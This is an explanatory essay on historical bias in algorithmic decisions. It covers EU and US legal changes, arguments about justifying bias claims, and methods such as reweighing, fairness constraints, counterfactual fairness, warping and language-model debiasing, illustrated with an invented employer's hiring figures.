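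The omnibus kept the duties to examine and correct bias and widened the permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, for that purpose. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could use such data. Now organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, may do so too. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Europe's data protection bodies asked in January for the permission to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text has that limit.

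This partly solves the problem of missing data on group membership, which prevents auditors in India from checking loans by caste. But it does not require anyone to collect the data, and the omnibus states that there is no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act still requires too much. A rejected applicant might object instead that employers have gained another 16 months without a duty to check.

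### The American retreat from disparate impact

American law has a similar idea, disparate-impact liability, which comes from the *Griggs* case about high school diplomas. An employer can be liable for a requirement that falls more heavily on one group, even without intending harm, unless the requirement is related to the job. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using such liability as far as possible, saying that it pressures employers to balance their workforces by race.

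The agencies followed in 2026. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate-impact rule (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department did the same in July and will now treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, Berry reported that the Federal Trade Commission had also ended disparate-impact cases (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Under those guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is evidence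 of adverse impact. The invented employer's rate for B is half its rate for A, so it would count as such evidence.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also withdrawn its 2020 guidance to lenders on special credit programmes for underserved communities, calling it outdated after the bureau's own cuts to fair-lending rules (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over those cuts. Rouzer (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Rouzer's own organisation is among those representing them.

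The Federal Trade Commission mainly argues that liability without intent exceeds its authority and in effect makes companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The worry about race is serious, because an employer that fears a lawsuit over rates of 60% and 30% could protect itself by quietly setting a quota. But it could also protect itself without deciding by race, either by looking for a test that predicts performance better or by showing that the certificate matters for the job, which is all that *Griggs* requires.

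Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue an employer themselves. But federal agencies are less likely to help them, and one applicant can't easily discover a pattern that shows up only across thousands of decisions.

A second order, in July 2025, required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, prioritize historical accuracy and are ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, and cited AI-generated pictures that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts.

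For factual requests, the order calls for what most users want. Neutrality is harder to define when a request has no factual answer. If a model is asked whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black management analysts, answering "no effort is needed" takes a side as much as answering "yes". The order allows value judgements that users ask for or can readily see, and sellers can meet that condition by disclosing the instructions they give a model. The same rule may work for private products, although the order covers only what the government buys.

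### Developers, untouched data and the people affected

There is a strong case against developers deciding on their own to change how an application depicts the world. Nobody elected them, and a user who sees a single altered picture or figure usually can't tell it was altered. If the developer's values are mistaken, the mistake affects every user at once.

Leaving the data alone does not avoid the problem, however, because even an employer that never alters a record has chosen its label, its features and its cut-off. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compares the belief that algorithms are objective with the older belief that colour-blind law is neutral, which critical race scholars attacked for hiding large inequalities. Wang and colleagues add that when people ignore past discrimination, they more easily attribute present gaps to innate differences.

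Both arguments are right, but each matters more for some systems than for others. When a user asks for a fact, the developer should supply it, since the user can check it against other sources and decide what to do about it. A system that decides who gets a job has no neutral setting, so the employer should say which aim it chose and why. If a request leaves the aim open, the developer can sometimes let the user choose. Google Translate, for example, can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender.

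Katyal, who doubted that the state would act, proposed that companies adopt codes of conduct, publish statements of how a system is likely to affect people, and protect employees who report problems. These ideas matter more as American agencies withdraw, but they depend heavily on companies being willing to expose themselves to criticism.

Suresh and Guttag wanted the people affected by a system to help weigh its harms. Those people often know things that developers don't. For example, a Dalit scholar could have told Google that deleting "Dalit" from a biography would offend the person it was meant to spare. Affected people also live with the consequences, which gives them a claim to be heard even when they have no new information to offer.

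People who take part in the decision may disagree. The 300 members of B who hold certificates do well under the employer's present rule and might want to keep it, while the other 700 might prefer paid courses or a different test. Applicants from A are also affected, and if everyone had one vote, a larger group could vote to keep its advantage. Participation therefore works best within limits already set by a law or constitution, as India's constitution does for caste. If an employer consults people only after fixing the label and the cut-off, they have little left to decide.

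### Values that nobody could reasonably reject

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that organisations have a duty to justify their decisions to the people concerned. The justification should rest on public reason, meaning principles that people with different moral and religious views could all accept. Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, replies that a society's shared assumptions may themselves be the problem, and calls for auditing those assumptions instead.

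Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, apply a similar principle to critics of algorithms. When a regulator or campaigner calls an algorithm biased, they argue, this amounts to a demand that somebody fix it or stop using it. It is authoritarian to press such a demand on people who could reasonably disagree. Most definitions of bias assume that inequality is wrong in itself and that anyone who adds to an unjust situation acts wrongly, and people can reasonably reject both assumptions. They therefore propose that an algorithm is biased against a group only if three conditions hold:

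- It is less accurate for that group than for others.
- Its use violates distributive justice by the most permissive standard that is still reasonable.
- Nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by shirking their responsibilities.

Their main example is a program that detects a serious eye disease in people with diabetes. Trained staff catch 90% of cases. If the program catches 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else, it widens the gap between groups but leaves everybody better off, so it does not count as biased. If it catches only 89% in that group, doctors who rely on it give those patients less than the normal standard of care, which is unacceptable on any reasonable view.

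Muralidharan and colleagues set a high bar for reasonable disagreement, which requires faultless reasoning, equally good evidence and adequate moral motivation. This is their answer to the objection that a sufficiently permissive theory could excuse anything. They argue that even libertarians have to condemn a lender that rejects Black applicants who pose the same risk as white ones. They also argue that libertarians have grounds to object to hiring tests that exclude a group without measuring fitness for the job, which is close to the rule in *Griggs*. The invented employer's practice would probably be permitted, because its certificate predicts performance and people can reasonably disagree about whether an employer must make up for bad schools.

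The proposal cannot identify historical bias in a model that predicts perfectly who will do well. Such a model would be equally accurate for both groups, so it would never count as biased, however unjust the history behind its 12-point gap. Muralidharan and colleagues might accept this and say that the complaint should be directed at the schools. But the rule of adopting the least demanding theory favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement, and people could reasonably disagree about that rule too.

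Muralidharan and colleagues start from much the same ideal as Binns, but they require the critic to justify the charge of bias to the employer, whereas Binns requires the employer to justify its model to the applicants it rejects. The critic and the employer both exercise some power, but the employer's power over an applicant is usually greater and more direct, which is a reason to ask the employer for a justification first. Muralidharan and colleagues limit what critics may demand of an organisation, but the organisation may still hold itself to a higher standard, because a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use imposes nothing on anyone else.

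## Correcting data and models for historical bias

Suppose the invented employer's chief executive decides that hiring 60% of group A and 30% of group B conflicts with the company's values, and asks her developers to correct the model. They can change the records it learns from, restrict what it may learn, or adjust the records of the people it scores. Each correction assumes something about the intended world, and several would leave the employer hiring exactly the same people.

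### Sampling and reweighing

The employer's developers could try the over-sampling that Suresh and Guttag suggest, to imitate the intended world in which B has as many certificates as A. They would use each of B's 300 certificate holders twice and drop 300 of its 700 non-holders at random. But 80% of holders and 40% of non-holders would still do well in the new data, so the model would give the same scores as before. The applicants would not change either, so still only 30% of those from B would hold a certificate.

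Reweighing keeps every record but counts some more heavily than others. Kamiran and Calders described it in a 2012 article, *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination*, and AIF360, a software toolkit, includes it. A record from group *s* with label *y* gets the weight

*W*(*s*, *y*) = P(*s*)P(*y*) / P(*s*, *y*)

The numerator is the share of records that this combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Half of the employer's records are from A, and 58% of people did well, so successes from A would make up 29% of the records if group and outcome were unrelated. They actually make up 32%, so each one counts as 0.29/0.32, or about 0.91, of a record.

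| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, did well | 640 | 0.91 | 580 |
| A, did not | 360 | 1.17 | 420 |
| B, did well | 520 | 1.12 | 580 |
| B, did not | 480 | 0.88 | 420 |

The success rate is now 58% in both groups. But a model that uses only the certificate makes almost the same predictions as before, giving holders a 78.5% chance of success instead of 80% and non-holders 41.4% instead of 40%. With a 50% cut-off, the employer hires the same people.

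The weights remove the link between group and outcome, but the historical disparity remains in the certificate feature. In the weighted data, 57.5% of group A and 32% of group B hold a certificate, and holding one still predicts who does well. Letting the model use group membership would not change who is hired either, because members of B without a certificate would score only 46%.

Reweighing assumes that in the intended world both groups would succeed at the present overall rate. Those outcomes match a world in which schools had shared the existing 900 certificates equally between the groups. In that world, however, 45% of each group would hold a certificate, whereas the weighted data roughly keep the actual distribution of certificates.

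Kamiran and Calders also discuss changing the labels. To reach 58% in both groups, the developers would have to mark 60 of B's failures as successes and 60 of A's successes as failures. The most plausible cases to change would be B's 60 certificate holders who did badly and 60 of A's non-holders who did well. Changing those would make the certificate look even more informative, with scores of 87% for holders and 35% for non-holders.

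These methods work better when the labels are wrong. According to the summary in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, one use for them is with data from a biased decision process. A model that uses group membership and is trained on the prejudiced managers' records scores B's certificate holders at 60%, below a 70% cut-off. After reweighing, B's holders score 71% and A's just over 70%, so the employer hires all the certificate holders in both groups.

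But reweighing also overcorrects. It puts B's non-holders at 42% and A's at 28%, although 40% of each would do well. It can't separate the 13 points of the recorded gap that came from the managers from the 12 that came from the schools, so it removes both.

### When a constraint recovers the right answer

Developers can instead leave the data unchanged and train the model to satisfy a fairness requirement. One such requirement is equal opportunity, under which the model must select the same share of the people in each group who would do well. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that this requirement can make a model more accurate if the training data are wrong in certain ways, although people often expect such requirements to reduce accuracy.

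Suppose the best possible rule selects 900 people in each group, of whom 600 are suitable and 300 are not. Two-thirds of B's suitable people are missing from the records, which leaves 200 suitable and 300 unsuitable people among those the rule would select. A model that minimises error on these records rejects them all, since that causes 200 errors instead of 300. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects all of B's suitable people must also reject all of A's. Rejecting both groups would remove 100 errors in B but add 300 in A, so the model keeps the best rule for both groups.

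The theorem covers missing and mislabelled people together. Let *r* be B's share of the population and *η* the best rule's error rate. Let *β*₊ and *β*₋ be the shares of B's suitable and unsuitable people who remain in the data, and *ν* the share of the remaining suitable people whom the records label unsuitable. The model with the fewest errors on the biased data, among those that satisfy equal opportunity, is the best rule for the true data if

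(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β*₊(1 − 2*ν*) − *ηβ*₋] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β*₋ − *ηβ*₊(1 − 2*ν*)] > 0

On the biased records, rejecting everyone looks best if the first condition fails, and selecting everyone looks best if the second fails. Both conditions hold, however bad the records are, when B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with other corrections.

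| Correction | Suitable people missing | Suitable people mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Equalized odds | Recovers | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting B's successes to match A's rate | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |
| Equal selection rates | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Equal opportunity or equalized odds recovers the best rule only under conditions like those above. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to any data distribution, provided that the best rule is already fair and is robust in a sense they define.

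The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the best rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, so the groups have equal base rates. It also assumes that bias removes or mislabels B's suitable people at random and that the developers have unlimited data. Blum and Stangl defend equal base rates by pointing to alleged crimes that occur at similar rates across groups but lead to very different arrest rates. Their theorem therefore suits measurement error, as in Oakland's drug arrest records, better than it suits historical bias.

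The invented employer's records are accurate, so, unlike in the theorem, there is no truer rule to recover. The employer's model selects 75% of the people in A who would do well and 46% of those in B. To equalise these percentages with the fewest errors, the employer would have to hire all of B's holders and 375 of its non-holders, chosen at random. It would then hire 67.5% of B and 60% of A, and 225 of the 375 would do badly. The employer might have good reasons to do this, but it would not make hiring more accurate, and the law may forbid a rule that depends on group.

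In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested how much data the method needs. They simulated two groups with equal base rates, deleted suitable members of the minority from the training data, and trained a simple model under equalized odds. The model matched the best rule on 84% of test cases with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000, and 98% with 30,000. At 3,000 examples, an ordinary model did better whenever 20% or less of the suitable minority members were missing.

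They then let the base rates differ. The further apart the rates were, the more the constrained model departed from the best rule, even with 30,000 examples. More data could not have helped, because the best rule no longer satisfied equalized odds.

### Counterfactual fairness

Equal opportunity compares groups and takes no account of why they differ. A causal method starts with an explanation of the difference. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote their test as an equation for one person at a time. For someone in group *a* with features *x*, the requirement is

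P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every other group *a*′. Here *Ŷ*(*a*′) is the prediction that the person would have received as a member of *a*′. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Use the person's record to estimate the background causes that group membership does not affect, such as talent or effort.
2. Change the person's group in the causal model.
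3. Work out the features and the prediction again, with the background causes held fixed.

A model is sure to pass the counterfactual fairness test if it uses only facts that group membership does not affect. Few recorded facts are like that, so developers usually have to estimate hidden ones. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to choose them. Members of one race also tend to choose red cars, but they drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that leaves out race, the protected attribute, and looks only at colour therefore overcharges them. If it also records race, it can subtract the part of the preference that race explains, and what remains is a better sign of aggression.

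"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its method on survey data about 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It predicts first-year grades from an entrance test and earlier college grades, assuming that race and sex affect the test score and both sets of grades. One fair model bases its predictions on an estimate of each student's hidden "knowledge". The other uses residuals, the amounts by which a student's test score and college grades are above or below what race and sex alone would predict.

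| Model | Typical error in predicted grade |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Fair, using residuals | 0.918 |
| Fair, using estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of the model that used every feature. This increase is modest, but Kusner and colleagues measured it against real first-year grades, which they believed to be biased by race and sex.

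The invented employer could replace each person's certificate value, 1 or 0, with a residual by subtracting the share of people in their group who hold certificates. Holders then get 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in B and 0.4 in A, while non-holders get −0.3 in B and −0.6 in A. A straight-line model fitted to these residuals scores holders at 86% in B and 74% in A, and non-holders at 46% in B and 34% in A. Both groups average 58%, which removes the gap in average scores. But only holders score above 50%, so the employer again hires the same people.

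The calculation also relies on an assumption that can't be right for a yes-or-no fact. If a certificate holder in B had belonged to A, the equations would give that person 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 certificates. Better equations would avoid this result, but there is no way to tell from the data which ones are true. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable would not generally be enough to identify the true set.

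### Moving records towards the intended world

Bothmann and colleagues approximate their fictitious world with an algorithm that they call warping. It has five steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram and list everything that the protected attribute affects, with causes before effects.
2. For the first feature on the list, find each person's rank among comparable members of the same group, such as people of the same age.
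3. Replace the person's value with the value at the same rank in the other group.
4. Repeat this for the remaining features and then for the outcome.
5. Train the model on the changed records, and change each new person's record in the same way before scoring it.

The last step matters because sampling and reweighing do not change new applicants' records. Keeping people's ranks is meant to preserve individual merit. A non-white person with few earlier offences compared with other non-white people of the same age will, after the adjustment, also have few compared with white people of that age.

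Bothmann and colleagues illustrated warping with the COMPAS data on reoffending. One 63-year-old non-white man had 23 earlier offences, which warping reduced to 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 83% to 30%. Predictions for non-white people fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, but rose for 24% of them. The average prediction for white people hardly changed, but the prediction for one 50-year-old white woman fell from 94% to 53%. Her record of 30 earlier offences stayed the same, but her prediction fell because the model had learned a weaker link between earlier offences and reoffending from the changed data.

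These changes are very large for a diagram with a handful of variables, and Bothmann and colleagues present them as an illustration, not as scores for a court to use. The method is also harder to apply to the invented employer, because all 700 non-holders in B have the same rank.

A follow-up, *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025), applied the method to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. It compared warping with fairadapt, another method that matches people by rank. On a scale where 1 means that a model's predictions favour both groups equally often, a model trained and tested on the original data scored 0.81, while models trained and tested on the changed data scored 0.99. Several other fairness measures, which usually conflict, also came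 close to 1, as they should when base rates are equal.

The label in this study was the lender's decision, so the data do not show who would have repaid. Leininger and colleagues treated the whole effect of race on approval as unjust and used six of more than 100 available variables. They note that the correction can leave some of this effect in place if the causal diagram is wrong.

They also mention that one could change white people's records to match Black people's instead, which would remove the effect of race equally well. The choice would matter a great deal to a court, because moving non-white defendants' records towards white defendants' lowers many risk scores, while the reverse would tend to raise scores and more people would go to jail.

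### Correcting a language model

A language model trains on billions of sentences, too many for anyone to draw a causal diagram, but developers can curate the text before training. They might add a copy of each sentence about a nurse, changing "she" to "he". This assumes an intended world where text links the job equally to both sexes. But if the original sentence is true of a particular nurse, the copy would be false. Caste is harder to swap than gender because surnames, districts and food can all indicate it. A filter that removes passages about caste abuse might also remove much of what Dalits have written about it.

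Post-training can correct one bias while another grows. After post-training, callbacks from the ten open models moved slightly towards Black and female applicants but further away from older ones.

*Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of how language models judge possible marriages, gives a reason to think such corrections may be shallow. GPT, Gemini and Llama all favoured couples of the same caste. When the researchers told the models to ignore caste and refuse biased viewpoints, differences between castes persisted. Llama's preference for same-caste couples shrank, but its ratings still depended on how close the two castes were in the hierarchy. The audit suggests that post-training shapes a part of the preference that responds to instructions, while a deeper part was probably learned from the model's original text. This is plausible, but the audit tested the effect of instructions in a prompt,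 not of post-training. A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

A system can also correct a language model's output as the model generates text. In AMBEDKAR, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues based on India's constitution, a small draft model proposes several candidates for the next word. A second model, the verifier, estimates how likely each candidate is after the original prompt and after a version with a key word reversed, such as "peaceful" for "violent". Both versions hide the names of castes and religions. The system picks the candidate whose probability changes least between the two, so that a violent context does not make one community's name more likely than a peaceful context would.

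To test AMBEDKAR, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues hid the names of castes and religions in sentences from Indian news and asked models to fill them in. The bias score is the percentage of hidden names that a model guesses correctly. With AMBEDKAR, the average score for religion fell by 26.4 points in the better of two setups. For caste, it fell by 15.1 points in one setup and 23.1 in the other. Each word took about 6% longer to produce. When OpenHathi, a model for Indian languages, was the draft model, the average fall across six religions was only about 13 points.

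Part of the improvement came from training the verifier on 10,000 questions and answers about equality in the constitution. The average caste score was 0.54 without correction, 0.40 with this training alone, 0.31 with the comparison of the two prompts but not the training, and 0.15 with the full system.

The bias score is a questionable measure of prejudice because it counts correct guesses. If a news report describes a Dalit protest about job quotas, a model that fills in "Dalit" is right, yet its score goes up. A model that wrongly fills in "Muslim" in a report of a crime does more harm and scores zero. The correction can also remove content worth keeping. In one example, a candidate feels discriminated against in an election, and the draft model makes the speaker a Dalit. The corrected version removes the complaint along with the caste association, and makes the speaker a teacher who recognises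 that identity can "influence public engagement in various ways".

The draft models were small or old, and the leading models of late 2026 might respond differently. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues accept that running two models may be impractical when one of them is closed.

### Test data with the same history

Developers normally test a corrected model on held-back records. If those records share the training data's historical bias, correcting the model towards the intended world will seem to make it worse. Leininger and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated loan data, which let them generate both a real and an intended world. They trained a series of models on the real-world data, each with a stronger penalty than the last for differences between the groups' average scores. The models with smaller differences performed worse on real-world test data but better on test data from the intended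 world.

Wick and colleagues simulated fair labels for their test data and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. Akpinar and colleagues give an example in which biased test data exaggerated the benefit of a correction. They trained models on data that under-represented one group and applied a correction. On test data with the same under-representation, the correction seemed to help more as the problem got worse, but on unbiased data the model hardly improved.

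The table shows the reversal using the invented employer's figures. It gives the share of all 2,000 people for whom each hiring rule would be right. In every row, the employer hires people from A only if they hold the certificate. The last column assumes that the certificate course teaches skills and that 300 more people in B had taken it.

| Whom the employer hires from B | Right in the real world | Right in the intended world |
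|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders | 69% | 63% |
| Holders and 300 others at random | 66% | 65% |
| Everyone | 62% | 68% |

The rules rank in opposite order in the two worlds. Leininger and colleagues would test them in the intended world, but this employer would then hire everyone in B, and 480 of those 1,000 people would do badly in their actual jobs.

Which column to trust depends on whether the recorded labels are false. If managers failed to credit good workers, the corrected labels describe what those workers did, and lower accuracy on the recorded labels is no loss. If the recorded labels are true but the schools were unjust, the corrected labels describe hypothetical workers. The employer then needs both columns: the recorded labels to estimate how its hires will perform, and the corrected labels to judge how much its decisions still follow the schools' old admissions.

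Developers can sometimes collect better labels for the first kind of problem, as the researchers who compared health spending with illness did, but they can only construct labels for the second. The Wisconsin study used the same methods to change both the training data and the test data. Good results there show that the methods removed the differences they were built to remove, but not that mortgage lending in a just society would look like the changed data.

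### Remedies outside the model

All these corrections use information the employer already has, and the certificate is a crude guide to who will do well. The employer could instead give every applicant a day of trial work. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of people who would do well pass the trial, as do 20% of those who wouldn't. The employer would then hire 65% of A and 56% of B without taking anyone's group into account. Of these hires, 89% from A and 83% from B would do well, compared with 80% of certificate holders.

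The gap in hiring falls from 30 points to 8, and the quality of the hires improves. This would cost money, and the employer would need 1,212 jobs instead of 900. If it had only 900, it could choose at random among those who passed, giving jobs to 48% of A and 42% of B. The remaining gap reflects a real difference in preparation, so a better test can't remove it.

If the course teaches skills, paying for 300 of B's non-holders to take it would raise the number who do well from 120 to 240. The employer's next records would then be closer to the intended world because the world had changed. The model could help find people to invite but, like Austria's model, it would not show who would gain most from the course.

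Organisations can also consider more ways to respond to a prediction. A court, for example, has options besides releasing or detaining the 63-year-old man whose predicted risk fell from 83% to 30% in the changed data. Changing the data did not make him any less likely to reoffend. A judge who thinks past discrimination should not disadvantage him could treat the 83% figure as a reason to offer him housing or treatment, with supervision to protect other people.

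Sometimes it is best not to use a model. The case for this is strongest when a wrong decision would do serious harm, the organisation has no second source to check its labels, and the people it turns down cannot practically appeal. But people would still have to make the decisions, and they may have the same prejudices that shaped the data. If St George's had simply switched off its program, applications would have gone back to the selectors whose choices it copied. An organisation that gives up a model therefore needs to check whatever replaces it for the same gaps between groups.
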